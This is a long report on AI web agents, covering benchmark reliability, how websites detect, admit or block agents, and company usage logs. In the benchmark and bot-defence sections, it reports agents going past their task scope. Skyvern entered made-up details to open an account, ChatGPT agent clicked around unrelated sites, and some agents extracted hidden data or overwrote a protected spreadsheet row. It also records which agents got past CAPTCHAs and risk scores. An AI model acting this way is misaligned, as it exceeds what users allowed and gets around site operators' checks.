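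Live-web benchmarks also go out of date. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original 2023 Mind2Web benchmark and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Old task sets make agents look worse than they are, because an agent cannot find a button that a site has removed.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent has the same chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself 50 times:

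```
99% per step:  0.99^50 = about 61%
98% per step:  0.98^50 = about 36%
```

A difference of one point per step, which a user would hardly notice, cuts the number of completed tasks by about two-fifths.

Longer tasks require much higher reliability at each step. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task when it performed one action at a time. In a simple model where one failed step fails the whole task, an agent that was 99% reliable at each step would complete about 4% of tasks that long. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9%, which corresponds to about 99.4% reliability per step in this model. It would need about 99.8% to complete half.

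Real agents don't fit the model well, mainly because they can recover from mistakes, such as by going back after opening the wrong fare page. If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps but corrects half of its errors, 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its completion rate over 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. If it corrects nine out of ten errors, the rate rises to about 90%.

Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads an expenses policy may then fill in several fields wrongly, and it may fail every time it has to use an awkward date picker. An agent that is 98% reliable on every step completes about 36% of 50-step tasks. If it is instead perfect on half of the tasks and 96% reliable per step on the other half, its average reliability is still 98%, but it completes about 56% of them.

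Error recovery could make a large difference, but in every model Yuan and colleagues analysed, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the activity. Completion fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models the researchers plotted completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

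Task length only partly explains how hard a task is for agents. Of the tasks that a person can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. In one of these tasks, a pop-up advertisement drifts across a hotel booking page. A person can close it easily, but the agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks.

### Typical failures

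Agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 could generally click buttons and write code, but more often had trouble keeping track of what the task required. In one purchase-order task, new messages in a team chat change the budget and the rules while the agent is working. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval for one of the purchases.

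Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. In a visa task, weaker agents submitted an application without the required financial evidence, although the simulated user was available to answer questions. Others completed the assigned task but caused damage in the process. One agent uploaded a software project as asked, but included a secret key that someone had left in one of the project's files.

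Clicking in the wrong place is still a problem for agents that work from screenshots. *WebFovea* focuses on cases where the model chooses the right action but the click misses. However, among the 122 failures that Dong and colleagues confirmed as genuine in their audit, bad planning and poor checking were more common than mistakes in carrying out an action. The audit used recordings of earlier agents, so these proportions may have changed.

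An agent may also complete a task in a way that few people would. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, and much of the rest on the visible screen. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean the agent used websites as a person does.

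### Time and cost compared with a person

The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 96 minutes. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75. These times are only roughly comparable, because the human figure covers all 108 tasks, while OpenAI's figures cover the offline subset and include attempts that left part of the task undone.

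In the June tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and fully completed about one task in five, so each completed task cost about $350. GPT-5.5 cost $25.50 per attempt and fully completed 13% of tasks, or about $196 per completed task. A person paid $40 an hour would cost about $64 for the median task.

Prices have since fallen, according to one company. Simular, an agent company that helped develop the benchmark, reports $15.70 per task and 28.25% full completion, according to Steel.dev. This is about $56 per completed task. None of these figures includes the time a person would need to check which tasks the agent completed correctly. If most attempts contain an error, the time spent checking them could be worth more than the savings.

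Short web tasks are much cheaper, and the choice of harness can affect the price more than the result. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 completed 36.7% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web with the SeeAct harness, at a total cost of $246. Using the Browser-Use harness instead raised the completion rate to 40% but increased the cost more than sixfold, to $1,577.

### Logins, payments and uncooperative websites

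Yuan and colleagues built their own copies of mail, banking and booking sites, partly to avoid blocks on automated visitors. In these tests, an agent can open a bank account that belongs to no real person, and a mistaken claim harms no one. In the hotel task with the moving pop-up, the agent must stop before the user enters personal information, so it never reaches the payment page.

Xue and colleagues used live sites but left out those with strong protection against bots, so Navigator's 78.7% is a score on websites that were unlikely to block it. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, one agent tried to look up a place to eat and met an error on one search engine, then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated visitors, on another. The auditors reasonably classed this as a broken task rather than the agent's failure, though a user would still have had no answer. How often real websites block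 agents, and how agents behave on pages written to take control of them, are measured separately.

The tests also leave out most of the time an agent spends waiting for its user's approval. In OSWorld 2.0, the simulated user is a program that can answer whenever the agent asks.

Rules about what an agent must not do can also lower its score. *WebForge* describes ST-WebAgentBench, which adds safety rules to WebArena tasks. Agents completed 24.3% of its tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule.

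## How websites recognise, admit or refuse AI agents

Benchmark designers mostly set up their tests so that websites don't block AI agents. On the live web, each site's operator decides which visitors to admit, usually with software that has to assess an unfamiliar visitor within seconds.

### What a visit reveals

When someone opens the rail operator's site, the server receives the visitor's network address before it sends any page. It can use the address to look up which company runs the network and whether other sites have reported abuse from it. The browser then sets up an encrypted connection, and its opening message lists the encryption methods it supports, which vary between programs. The request for the page includes any cookie from an earlier visit and a "user agent", a line in which the software gives its name and version.

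Once the page loads, its code can read the screen size, the installed fonts, the number of processor cores and many other details. Together these make up a browser fingerprint, which can identify a visitor who has no cookie. The code can also record typing, scrolling and mouse movements. If the visitor signs in, the operator can add the account's age and purchase history to this data.

Some of these details are very distinctive. ChatGPT agent's cloud browser reported 13 processor cores in visits recorded by Fayolle and colleagues, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found the same number on a separate test site. Other details can be false, since any program can put another program's name in its user agent, although a mismatch with the rest of the fingerprint may reveal this.

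### Notices, puzzles and risk scores

The oldest check is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's operator lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Nothing enforces it, and agents that carry out a user's task often ignore it. The developers of six of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* explicitly state that their crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk, respect the file. For 16 of the 30, the index found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of access.

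Site operators wrote the rules in robots.txt for crawlers, and a person who opens the same page in Chrome never reads them. If an agent is only a user's browser with a different way of clicking, the rules arguably don't cover it and it can ignore them. A site operator may answer that one user can send an agent to hundreds of pages in the time she would take to read one. Neither argument settles whether the operator has a legal right to refuse the agent.

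With user-agent filtering, a server refuses any software whose stated name is on a list, which stops only programs that give their real names. A proof-of-work check makes the visitor's browser solve a calculation before the page opens. This takes little computing for one visitor but a great deal for a program visiting millions of pages. CAPTCHAs set a task that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software.

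Many sites now use background risk scores, often without showing a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1, with low scores for likely automation. According to *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), a study of AI agents that fill in surveys, Google does not fully disclose the method, but it draws on the visitor's behaviour and history. An account or browser with a long, ordinary history can therefore raise the score considerably. Each site decides what to do with the score. The survey study treated 0.5 or less as a failure, but a shop afraid of losing customers could choose a lower cut-off.

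Cloudflare's equivalent, Turnstile, checks the browser in the background and shows a challenge if the result is inconclusive. About 23% of websites used Cloudflare's services in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite, so a change to the company's default settings can affect agents across much of the web.

An agent may not detect that a site has refused it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that some sites serve misleading content to visitors they identify as bots. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends bots to decoy pages written by AI, to waste their time. An agent that mistook such a page for the real one could pass false information to its user.

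### Six agents on ten test sites

Fayolle and colleagues, mostly at the French research institute Inria and the University of Lille, built ten nearly identical websites. They left one unprotected and put a different defence, or combination of defences, on each of the others. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026 they sent six web agents to the sites, along with simpler scrapers, scripted browsers and people. They analysed 1,383 of the 1,449 visits they began. Cloudflare had blocked most of the rest before they reached the researchers' servers.

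All six agents got past robots.txt and user-agent filtering. The table shows how they did against the other defences in their ordinary modes. Anubis is a proof-of-work check and Prosopo is a CAPTCHA. "Cloudflare bot settings" means its free Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots together.

| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Anubis | Turnstile | Cloudflare bot settings | Open-source defences combined | Cloudflare defences combined |
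|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Claude for Chrome (Sonnet 4.5) | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| ChatGPT agent | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Stopped | Admitted | Admitted | Stopped |
| Browser Use (local) | Admitted | Stopped | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Stopped | Admitted |
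| Skyvern | Stopped | Timed out | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Stopped | Admitted |
| Crawl4AI | Admitted | Stopped | Admitted | Admitted | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 were the only agents that every defence admitted. Claude for Chrome failed the Prosopo CAPTCHA when it used Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model. Crawl4AI had an easier task because it only had to read an identifier from the page, while the other agents had to submit a form.

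"Admitted" in this table means that the agent got through under at least one of two prompts, so it does not indicate a success rate. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in all 20 attempts, and some agents running on Claude models cited safety rules against getting around such checks. A user might therefore be stopped at that CAPTCHA because Claude won't attempt it, even if the site would have let Claude in.

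Turnstile left ChatGPT agent in an endless state of verification without formally refusing it, probably because of something in the headers, the information sent with each request. ChatGPT agent sometimes responded by visiting the researchers' other test sites and clicking buttons there. Skyvern, when stuck at the Prosopo CAPTCHA, sometimes went to Prosopo's own website and entered made-up details to create an account. Neither approach got the agent past the check. The prompt had named one site, so both agents had gone outside the scope of the task.

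Two agents, Browser Use and Crawl4AI, also offer "stealth" modes meant to avoid detection, but these often did worse than the ordinary modes. For example, reCAPTCHA let both agents through in their ordinary modes and blocked both in stealth mode.

The results depend on where the visits came from. Cloudflare's bot settings admitted even cURL, a basic download program that identifies itself by name. Fayolle and colleagues think this was because they used university addresses with a good reputation. Cloudflare might have blocked the same program on a rented server. The researchers tested the agents in early 2026, and several changed noticeably even during the study.

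### Why an agent can be admitted and still be recognisable

The same study found that every agent left traces that distinguished it from people and from the other agents. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on four-fifths of the fingerprints and tested it on the rest. It identified the kind of visitor correctly 60% of the time using network addresses alone, 93% using browser details alone, and 99.3% using address, connection and browser details together.

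The classifier's task was much easier than the defences'. The researchers trained it on labelled examples of each agent and tested it only on categories of visitor it had already learned. A working site receives visits from agents and browsers that nobody has labelled. The people in the study made only 40 visits, all from the researchers' two computers, so each test included about eight human visits. That is too few to tell how often the classifier would mistake an unusual customer for an agent.

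Those mistakes are costly for a business. Suppose the rail operator gets 10,000 visits in a day and agents make 100 of them. A detector that catches every agent but mistakes 1% of people for agents would turn away 100 agents and 99 customers. Most operators would rather let some agents in, so they set their checks loosely. An agent can therefore pass a check even when the site's records contain plenty of evidence that it is an agent.

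An operator may also recognise an agent and want its business. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a train ticket, which some operators might welcome while blocking programs that copy their pages. A check that sorts visitors only into people and bots has no suitable category for such an agent.

Detectors designed before web agents became common have that problem. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested several on visits by agents. Two of the more sophisticated detectors mistook 39.1% and 34.5% of the agents for people. A simpler one caught them all, but it relied on features that happened to differ between agents and people in the test, and the paper calls this kind of detection brittle.

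### Typing, scrolling and the mouse

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, studied what visitors do after a site admits them. They built a site where visitors could book a flight, shop or reply in a forum, and ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each: ChatGPT agent, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

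The agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked, while the students' pointers travelled across the page. The students also typed more slowly and much less evenly. A classifier called FP-Agent, trained on 50 measures of behaviour, had an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means that every visitor was labelled correctly. With browser fingerprints alone, the score was 0.82.

This result differs from the French study's, where browser details alone were enough in most cases. The difference comes largely from the computers used. Wang and colleagues ran several agents on the same Mac, where Atlas, Claude and Browser Use produced identical fingerprints, so the classifier could distinguish those three only by their behaviour.

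When the researchers trained FP-Agent on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone. Adding browser details brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. The scores also fall when one agent is mistaken for another, an error that matters little to an operator who only wants to know whether a visitor is human.

AgentShield, a second behavioural detector, gives visitors forms that change as they fill them in, and measures mouse movement, how long they hold down each key and how quickly they react to each field. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that AgentShield's evaluation included agents instructed to imitate people, and that FP-Agent's published measures leave out pointer speed and acceleration.

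FP-Agent's human sample consisted only of undergraduates at one university. People who dictate text or navigate by keyboard may, like some agents, produce no mouse movement or fill a whole field at once. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often a behavioural check would lock such people out. They tested agents that were not trying to hide, and they warn that detection could get harder as agents become better at imitating people.

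Behavioural checks also take time. FP-Agent needed about a minute of activity to reach its best results using all its measures, and about three minutes using behaviour alone. An agent could read the fares and leave the site before then.

Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, and the other six completed all three tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identified itself. The comparison didn't cover the more configurable controls that Cloudflare sells to larger customers.

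### Signed requests

An agent can also identify itself in a way that others cannot easily copy. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the company that runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request, and the website fetches the published key to check the signature. According to *verified agents*, documentation from the small security company Edge Network, the signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting, so someone who copied it could not use it on a different site.

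A valid signature shows which company's system sent the request. It doesn't identify the user or show that they approved the task. The site still has to decide whether to trust the company. Edge Network's documentation says verified agents are admitted by default, and in its sample code, a site accepts visitors who score as human and blocks unidentified automation.

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category for "signed agents" in August 2025. Operators apply to join, sign their requests and agree to a policy. Cloudflare's customers can then set rules for these agents separately from other bots. Two months later, Amazon added a preview of Web Bot Auth to a cloud browser it rents to developers. In *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*, Raman and Vasilakakis (2025) describe plans to give each Amazon customer its own keys, which would let a site distinguish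 one company's agents from another's.

The general method for signing web requests is complete, but the Web Bot Auth standard is unfinished. *terms.txt* (2026), a September proposal for how sites could state their terms to agents, still cites it as a draft.

The 2025 AI Agent Index found that only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. It also found that 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six explicitly used browser names and home or local IP addresses that made their traffic look like a person's. The index came out before OpenAI replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, so it does not show whether the newer product signs its requests.

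AI agents have gained little so far by signing their requests. In the French study, ChatGPT agent signed its requests and got stuck at Turnstile, while OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome looked like ordinary Chrome and got in. The researchers did not trace the problem to the signature, and they did not test a site set up to accept signed agents. In the Californian study, the only agent that Cloudflare fully blocked had registered with Cloudflare. If identifying an agent makes it easier to block, its maker has a reason not to identify it until enough sites give identified agents some benefit.

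Wang and colleagues draw a related conclusion. Because signing is voluntary, a site still needs some way to detect the agents that don't sign.

### Interfaces and payment protocols

Site operators can also give agents a separate interface, such as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes sites that now accept agents as users, and cites an official MCP server from GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. A rail operator with such a server could offer fares and bookings as separate operations and limit how often each agent used them. It would no longer need to check whether a visitor's mouse moved naturally.

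Cloudflare has a simpler tool for sites that publish information. Markdown for Agents, introduced in February 2026, provides pages as lightly formatted text. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* argues that the code that lays out a page for people wastes bandwidth and adds to the text a model has to read. Cloudflare also wants agents to be able to find and pay for services. It already lets publishers charge AI crawlers for each page, though Wang and colleagues point out that a publisher must detect a crawler before billing it.

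When an agent buys something for a user, the shop and the card company need evidence that she agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with digitally signed records of what the user authorised. Google Cloud describes AP2 as an open protocol developed with payments and technology companies, and says shops will also need further protection against fraud. It recommends combining AP2 with reCAPTCHA's transaction risk scores, which shops already use to catch criminals testing stolen cards. An authorised agent could therefore still have a payment refused because the transaction looked risky.

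It is hard to say how widely shops accept such payments. Google and Cloudflare have announced protocols and partners, but there seem to be no published counts of the shops that use the protocols or the purchases agents complete through them.

### Phone numbers, identity documents and bank accounts

Some checks require something that a browser cannot supply. A site may send a code to a phone number, compare an identity document with a live image of the applicant's face, or require a bank account in the same name. Banks in most countries must verify a customer's identity before opening an account. These checks tie the account to a person or company that the site's operator can hold responsible, and they work much the same whether a human or an agent filled in the form.

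Identity checks usually delay an agent with delegated access until the user enters a code from her phone or approves a payment with her face. A system that isn't acting for a user has nobody whose name and documents it can legitimately present.

Researchers have measured phone, identity and bank checks much less than CAPTCHAs. Neither Fayolle and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included these checks on their test sites, so an agent that got through every defence in the French study might still be unable to open a bank account.

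The available evidence is anecdotal. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Bruce Schneier reproduces messages from senders who describe themselves as AI agents. One, signed "Tenner", links to a list of the services it tried and what stopped it at each. It reports that it could sign up for services but could not get access to money ("Open at the identity layer, closed at the capital layer"). Another says that most mail providers would not accept messages from its server's address, so it had to send email through someone else's service.

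Nobody has independently confirmed these accounts, and a person could have written them or chosen which sites the agent tried. The complaint about email is at least plausible, because mail providers have long rejected messages from unfamiliar servers to block spam.

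## What records of real use show

Website operators can see that an agent has visited but usually don't know what its user asked for. The companies that run agents log those requests, and several have published studies of them.

### What people asked Comet to do

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of a browser agent's users. It analysed desktop use of Perplexity's Comet browser from its launch on 9 July 2025 to 22 October. Five of the six researchers worked at Perplexity and the other at Harvard.

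The researchers counted a request as "agentic" only if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar, through a connector. A web search alone did not count. They took a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent and ran all of their agentic requests through an automated classifier, which assigned each request one of 90 tasks based on a reworded description of what the user wanted. In a check on 1,000 requests, the classifier agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time on the broad topic and 81% on the task.

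Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning and research for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4%, followed by summarising research, editing documents and searching for products. The agent worked most often in Google's document tools (12% of requests), followed by email (11%), LinkedIn (9%), YouTube (7%) and Amazon (3.5%). Documents, email and LinkedIn mostly require a login, which means much of this use depended on users giving the agent access to their accounts.

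Users asked the agent to look for things much more often than they asked it to buy or book them. The table shows how often each kind of request included a search and how often it included the final step, though one request can include both.

| Subject of the request | Search | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and other transport | 93% | Book: 9.5% |
| Lodging | 93% | Book: 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 74% | Book: 25% |
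| Goods | 72% | Buy: under 5% |
| Services | 55% | Buy: 20% |
| Email | 49% | Send: 9.6% |
| Job applications | 57% | Complete the application: 66% |

About a fifth of the requests about goods asked the agent to put something in the basket, so some users may have let it do the shopping and then made the payment themselves. Job applications were a clear exception to the general pattern. Users were also fairly willing to let the agent write in public. A third of the requests about social media and messaging involved creating a post or message. Requests to play online games made up 2.4% of the total, more than four times the share for sending email.

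The classifier recorded what users wanted, so a request to book a flight counted even if the airline's site blocked the agent. Yang and colleagues left the agent's success rate for later research. They also excluded requests that triggered more than one browser or connector call, which they describe as rare.

Comet's first users were not typical of the public. People working in digital technology were the largest occupational group, at 28% of the agent's users. The study left out business accounts. Perplexity had opened Comet to university students in September and promoted it on campuses, which probably raised the share of coursework.

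People who had access to Comet from its first day in July were 4.3% of its users but made 18.9% of agentic requests. On average, each made nine times as many requests as a user who got access when Comet opened to everyone on 2 October. Much of that gap arises because the July group had Comet for 15 weeks of the study and the October group had it for three. Per week of access, the July group made less than twice as many requests per user.

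### How long agents work alone

Perplexity's next study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), covered Computer, an agent for longer jobs that the company released in February 2026. It compared sessions in which people had sent nearly identical opening requests to Computer and to Perplexity's ordinary search assistant. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, and the search assistant for 33 seconds. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the comparison used 10,000 pairs of requests from 8,357 people, who were disproportionately heavy users and paying subscribers.

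The study also estimates that Computer cut the time for a matched task from 269 minutes to 36. The researchers calculated the 269 minutes rather than timing people. As PPC Land explains, they assumed that someone with only the search assistant would do all the other steps by hand, and they estimated how long each step would take. The study measured quality by whether users complained, corrected the agent or tried again in their next message, so a user who accepted a wrong answer without noticing would count as satisfied.

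In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most stretches of unattended work are much shorter. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median of about 45 seconds from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The longest stretches, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. They then shortened somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and many people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. A Computer session can contain several such stretches, so its 26 minutes and Claude Code's 45 seconds are not directly comparable.

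### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could let it take every action without asking. In Anthropic's logs, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. People whose agents send emails have no equivalent test, and they can't stop a wrong email after it has been sent.

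These experienced users were also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from less trusting users giving up before then.

Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, in 12% it lacked a credential or some other access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting.

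To look beyond coding, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Nearly half were still for software engineering. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a person involved in some way and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic checked some of these labels by hand and found that Claude had sometimes labelled a person as involved when none was, so 73% is probably too high.

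The 0.8% figure is easy to misread, because it is a share of individual calls and a task may need dozens. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task of 50 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one:

```
1 - 0.992^50 = about 33%
```

They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most tasks would have none and some would have several. Anthropic could not link calls by customers' agents into whole tasks or tell real actions from tests. It believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security evaluations.

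### Who reads the logs

OpenAI has studied its coding agent, Codex, in much the same way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses automated classifiers so that researchers do not have to read users' messages. It treats individual users, organisations and OpenAI's own staff as separate groups. The staff have no usage limits, and the study describes them as unrepresentative of a typical workplace.

Automated classification protects users' privacy, but it prevents outsiders from checking the labels against the original requests. The company that sells the agent chooses the categories, runs the classifier and decides which totals to publish. The figures may still be accurate, and the companies themselves reported most of the weaknesses described above. However, a classifier's errors may all lean in the same direction, as Claude's did on human involvement, and a larger sample would not correct them.

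The published logs also cover only part of the world. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing research focuses on platforms based in the United States and that evidence about Chinese ones is limited. It also finds little evidence on which outside systems agents reach.

### Three kinds of AI visitor

Networks that carry traffic for many websites can count visits from several companies' AI systems. Their figures for "AI traffic" usually combine crawlers that copy pages in bulk to train models, assistants that fetch a page to answer a user's question, and browser agents that fill in and submit forms.

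Cloudflare labels AI crawlers by the purpose their operators declare. Its "user action" label covers visits made in response to a specific prompt, such as a request to look for flights. Cloudflare has no separate label for agents that click and submit, while HUMAN Security, which detects bots for about 1,200 customers, counts browser-style agents separately. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives HUMAN Security's figures for 2025. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figures for July to September 2026.

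| Activity | Cloudflare, share of AI crawler requests | HUMAN Security, share of AI-driven traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | 47.6% | 68% |
| Fetching pages for immediate use | 3.7% ("user action") | 32% (all scraping for immediate use) |
| Operating pages as a browser agent | No separate figure | 1.7% |

Most of the remaining Cloudflare requests came from crawlers with mixed purposes (38.9%) and crawlers that build search indexes (8.3%). The two companies' figures differ partly because their customers and definitions differ. Collecting training data is the largest activity in both companies' data.

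Cloudflare can also change the labels on past requests. TechnologyChecker downloaded the August 2026 figures twice and found that the search share had fallen from 16.5% to 8.4% because Cloudflare had moved requests from "search" to "training". The user-action share, which had doubled in a year from 1.8% to 3.7%, was the same in both downloads.

### How the totals inflate claims about agents

PPC Land reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted figures on 3 June 2026 showing that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content and people made the rest. HotHardware attributed the surge in automated traffic to sophisticated AI agents that navigate the web much as people do. Cloudflare encouraged this reading in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, where Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear use "agent traffic" to mean all non-human internet traffic.

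Most of that traffic has probably had little to do with AI. In 2025, according to PPC Land, bots unrelated to AI made 47.9% of requests for web pages and people made 43.5%. Google's crawler, which serves both its search engine and its AI models, made 4.5%. All other AI bots made 4.2%, according to Cloudflare.

Users' questions prompt few of the visits AI bots make. Google's crawler and the other AI bots made 8.7% of page requests in 2025, but users' actions prompted only 1.8% of AI crawler requests in the third quarter. If both figures cover roughly the same bots, visits prompted by a user's question made up about 0.16% of page requests, or roughly one in 600.

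Even these visits mostly do not resemble a person browsing. Fayolle and colleagues observed that chat assistants typically fetch a page without clicking anything on it. Search Engine Land's *Googlebot dominates web crawling in 2025 as AI bots surge*, which reports that user-action crawling grew more than fifteenfold in 2025, nonetheless describes the growth as a rise in bots that "simulate human behavior".

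Counting requests creates a further distortion, because a few fast crawlers can outweigh a large number of human visitors.

Network counts can also miss agents. Cloudflare launched its category for agents that sign their requests with four partners: ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Traffic counts are likely to record an unsigned agent in a user's own browser as a person. Comet alone had millions of users by October 2025, though many never used its agent. Browser agents therefore probably make more visits than the declared traffic suggests, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many more.

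### Advertising, tests and actual use

According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, Perplexity advertised Comet for "everything that can be delegated" and gave inboxes, groceries, finances and holidays as examples. In the logs, email management, travel, and investments and banking together made up about 15% of agentic requests. Coursework, which was not among those examples, made up 13%.

People may avoid some advertised uses of agents because they have trouble with them. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed the marketing of 102 commercial agents and then asked 31 people to try typical advertised tasks with Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents often did not work as participants expected and were poor at recognising when they needed help. Logs contain only what people chose to ask, so they don't show whether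 a task is rare because few people want it done or because users tried it once and gave up.

Benchmarks and logs also cover different work. The long tests described earlier require an agent to finish an expense claim or a purchase order, while Comet's users mostly wanted help finding, summarising and drafting. A low score on long tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well Comet served most of those requests. It is more relevant to products such as Computer, where users hand over a whole job.

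Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle. It compares the longest runs in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the model would run. A fast model could do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the gap does not show that users are holding it back. Users would also have good reason to keep checking work that has only a 50% chance of success.

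## Whether the system acts for a user or on its own

Almost every session in the companies' logs comes from a person's request. Makers and journalists still call many of these products "autonomous", a word that can also describe a program that rents its own server and works for months without a request from anyone. An assistant with delegated access can open only what its user could open, while an independent system has to get its own accounts, money and computing power.

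### Six questions about any agent

Six questions help to tell whether a system acts for a user or on its own: who starts the task, whose account the system uses, whose machine connects to the website, who pays, what persists after the task ends, and who can stop the system and is responsible for what it does. The table gives the usual answers for four kinds of system.

| | Chatbot with search | Local browser agent | Cloud agent on a schedule | Agent with its own accounts |
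|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the task | The user, with each message | The user, with each request | The user once, then a clock or an event | An operator once, then the agent itself |
| Whose account | Usually none | The user's, through her open sessions | The user's, through connectors or saved sessions | Accounts opened for the agent |
| Whose machine connects | The provider's | The user's | The provider's | A server that the operator or the agent rents |
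| Who pays | The user, for the service only | The user, with a card saved on the site | The user, within limits she sets | The operator's deposit, or money the agent earns |
| What persists | The conversation | Whatever the agent changed on the site | The schedule, the sessions and any files | Accounts, balances and running programs |
| Who can stop it and answers for it | The user or the provider | The user, by closing the browser | The user or the provider, if either is paying attention | Whoever controls the server, the model or the money |

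If a user asks her browser agent to buy a train ticket, the request, the account, the computer and the card are all hers, so the rail operator can hold her to the booking as if she had clicked the buttons herself.

Outsiders have more trouble telling whether a scheduled agent is acting for a user. A task that checks train fares every night connects from a data centre at three in the morning, perhaps long after the user has forgotten it, so to the rail operator it looks much like an independent program. But even an OpenAI dot, which has its own cloud computer, has only delegated access, because it works towards a goal its user set, in apps the user connected.

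One way to tell whether a system acts for a user or on its own is to consider what happens if the user cancels her subscription and card and revokes her permissions. The browser agent and the dot would stop working, but an agent with its own accounts would continue until its money ran out or someone else intervened.

Most agents described as independent use a model on a company's servers, through an account that a person opened. The company can cut off the agent's access to the model by closing that account. An agent that runs a downloadable model on a rented server doesn't need an account with the model's maker, but the hosting company can still switch the server off.

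The six questions can also have mixed answers for one product. An agent may use its user's account from a company's machine, or spend its user's money through the company's account. The question of whose machine connects largely decided the first appeal over AI agents under the main American anti-hacking law.

### The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

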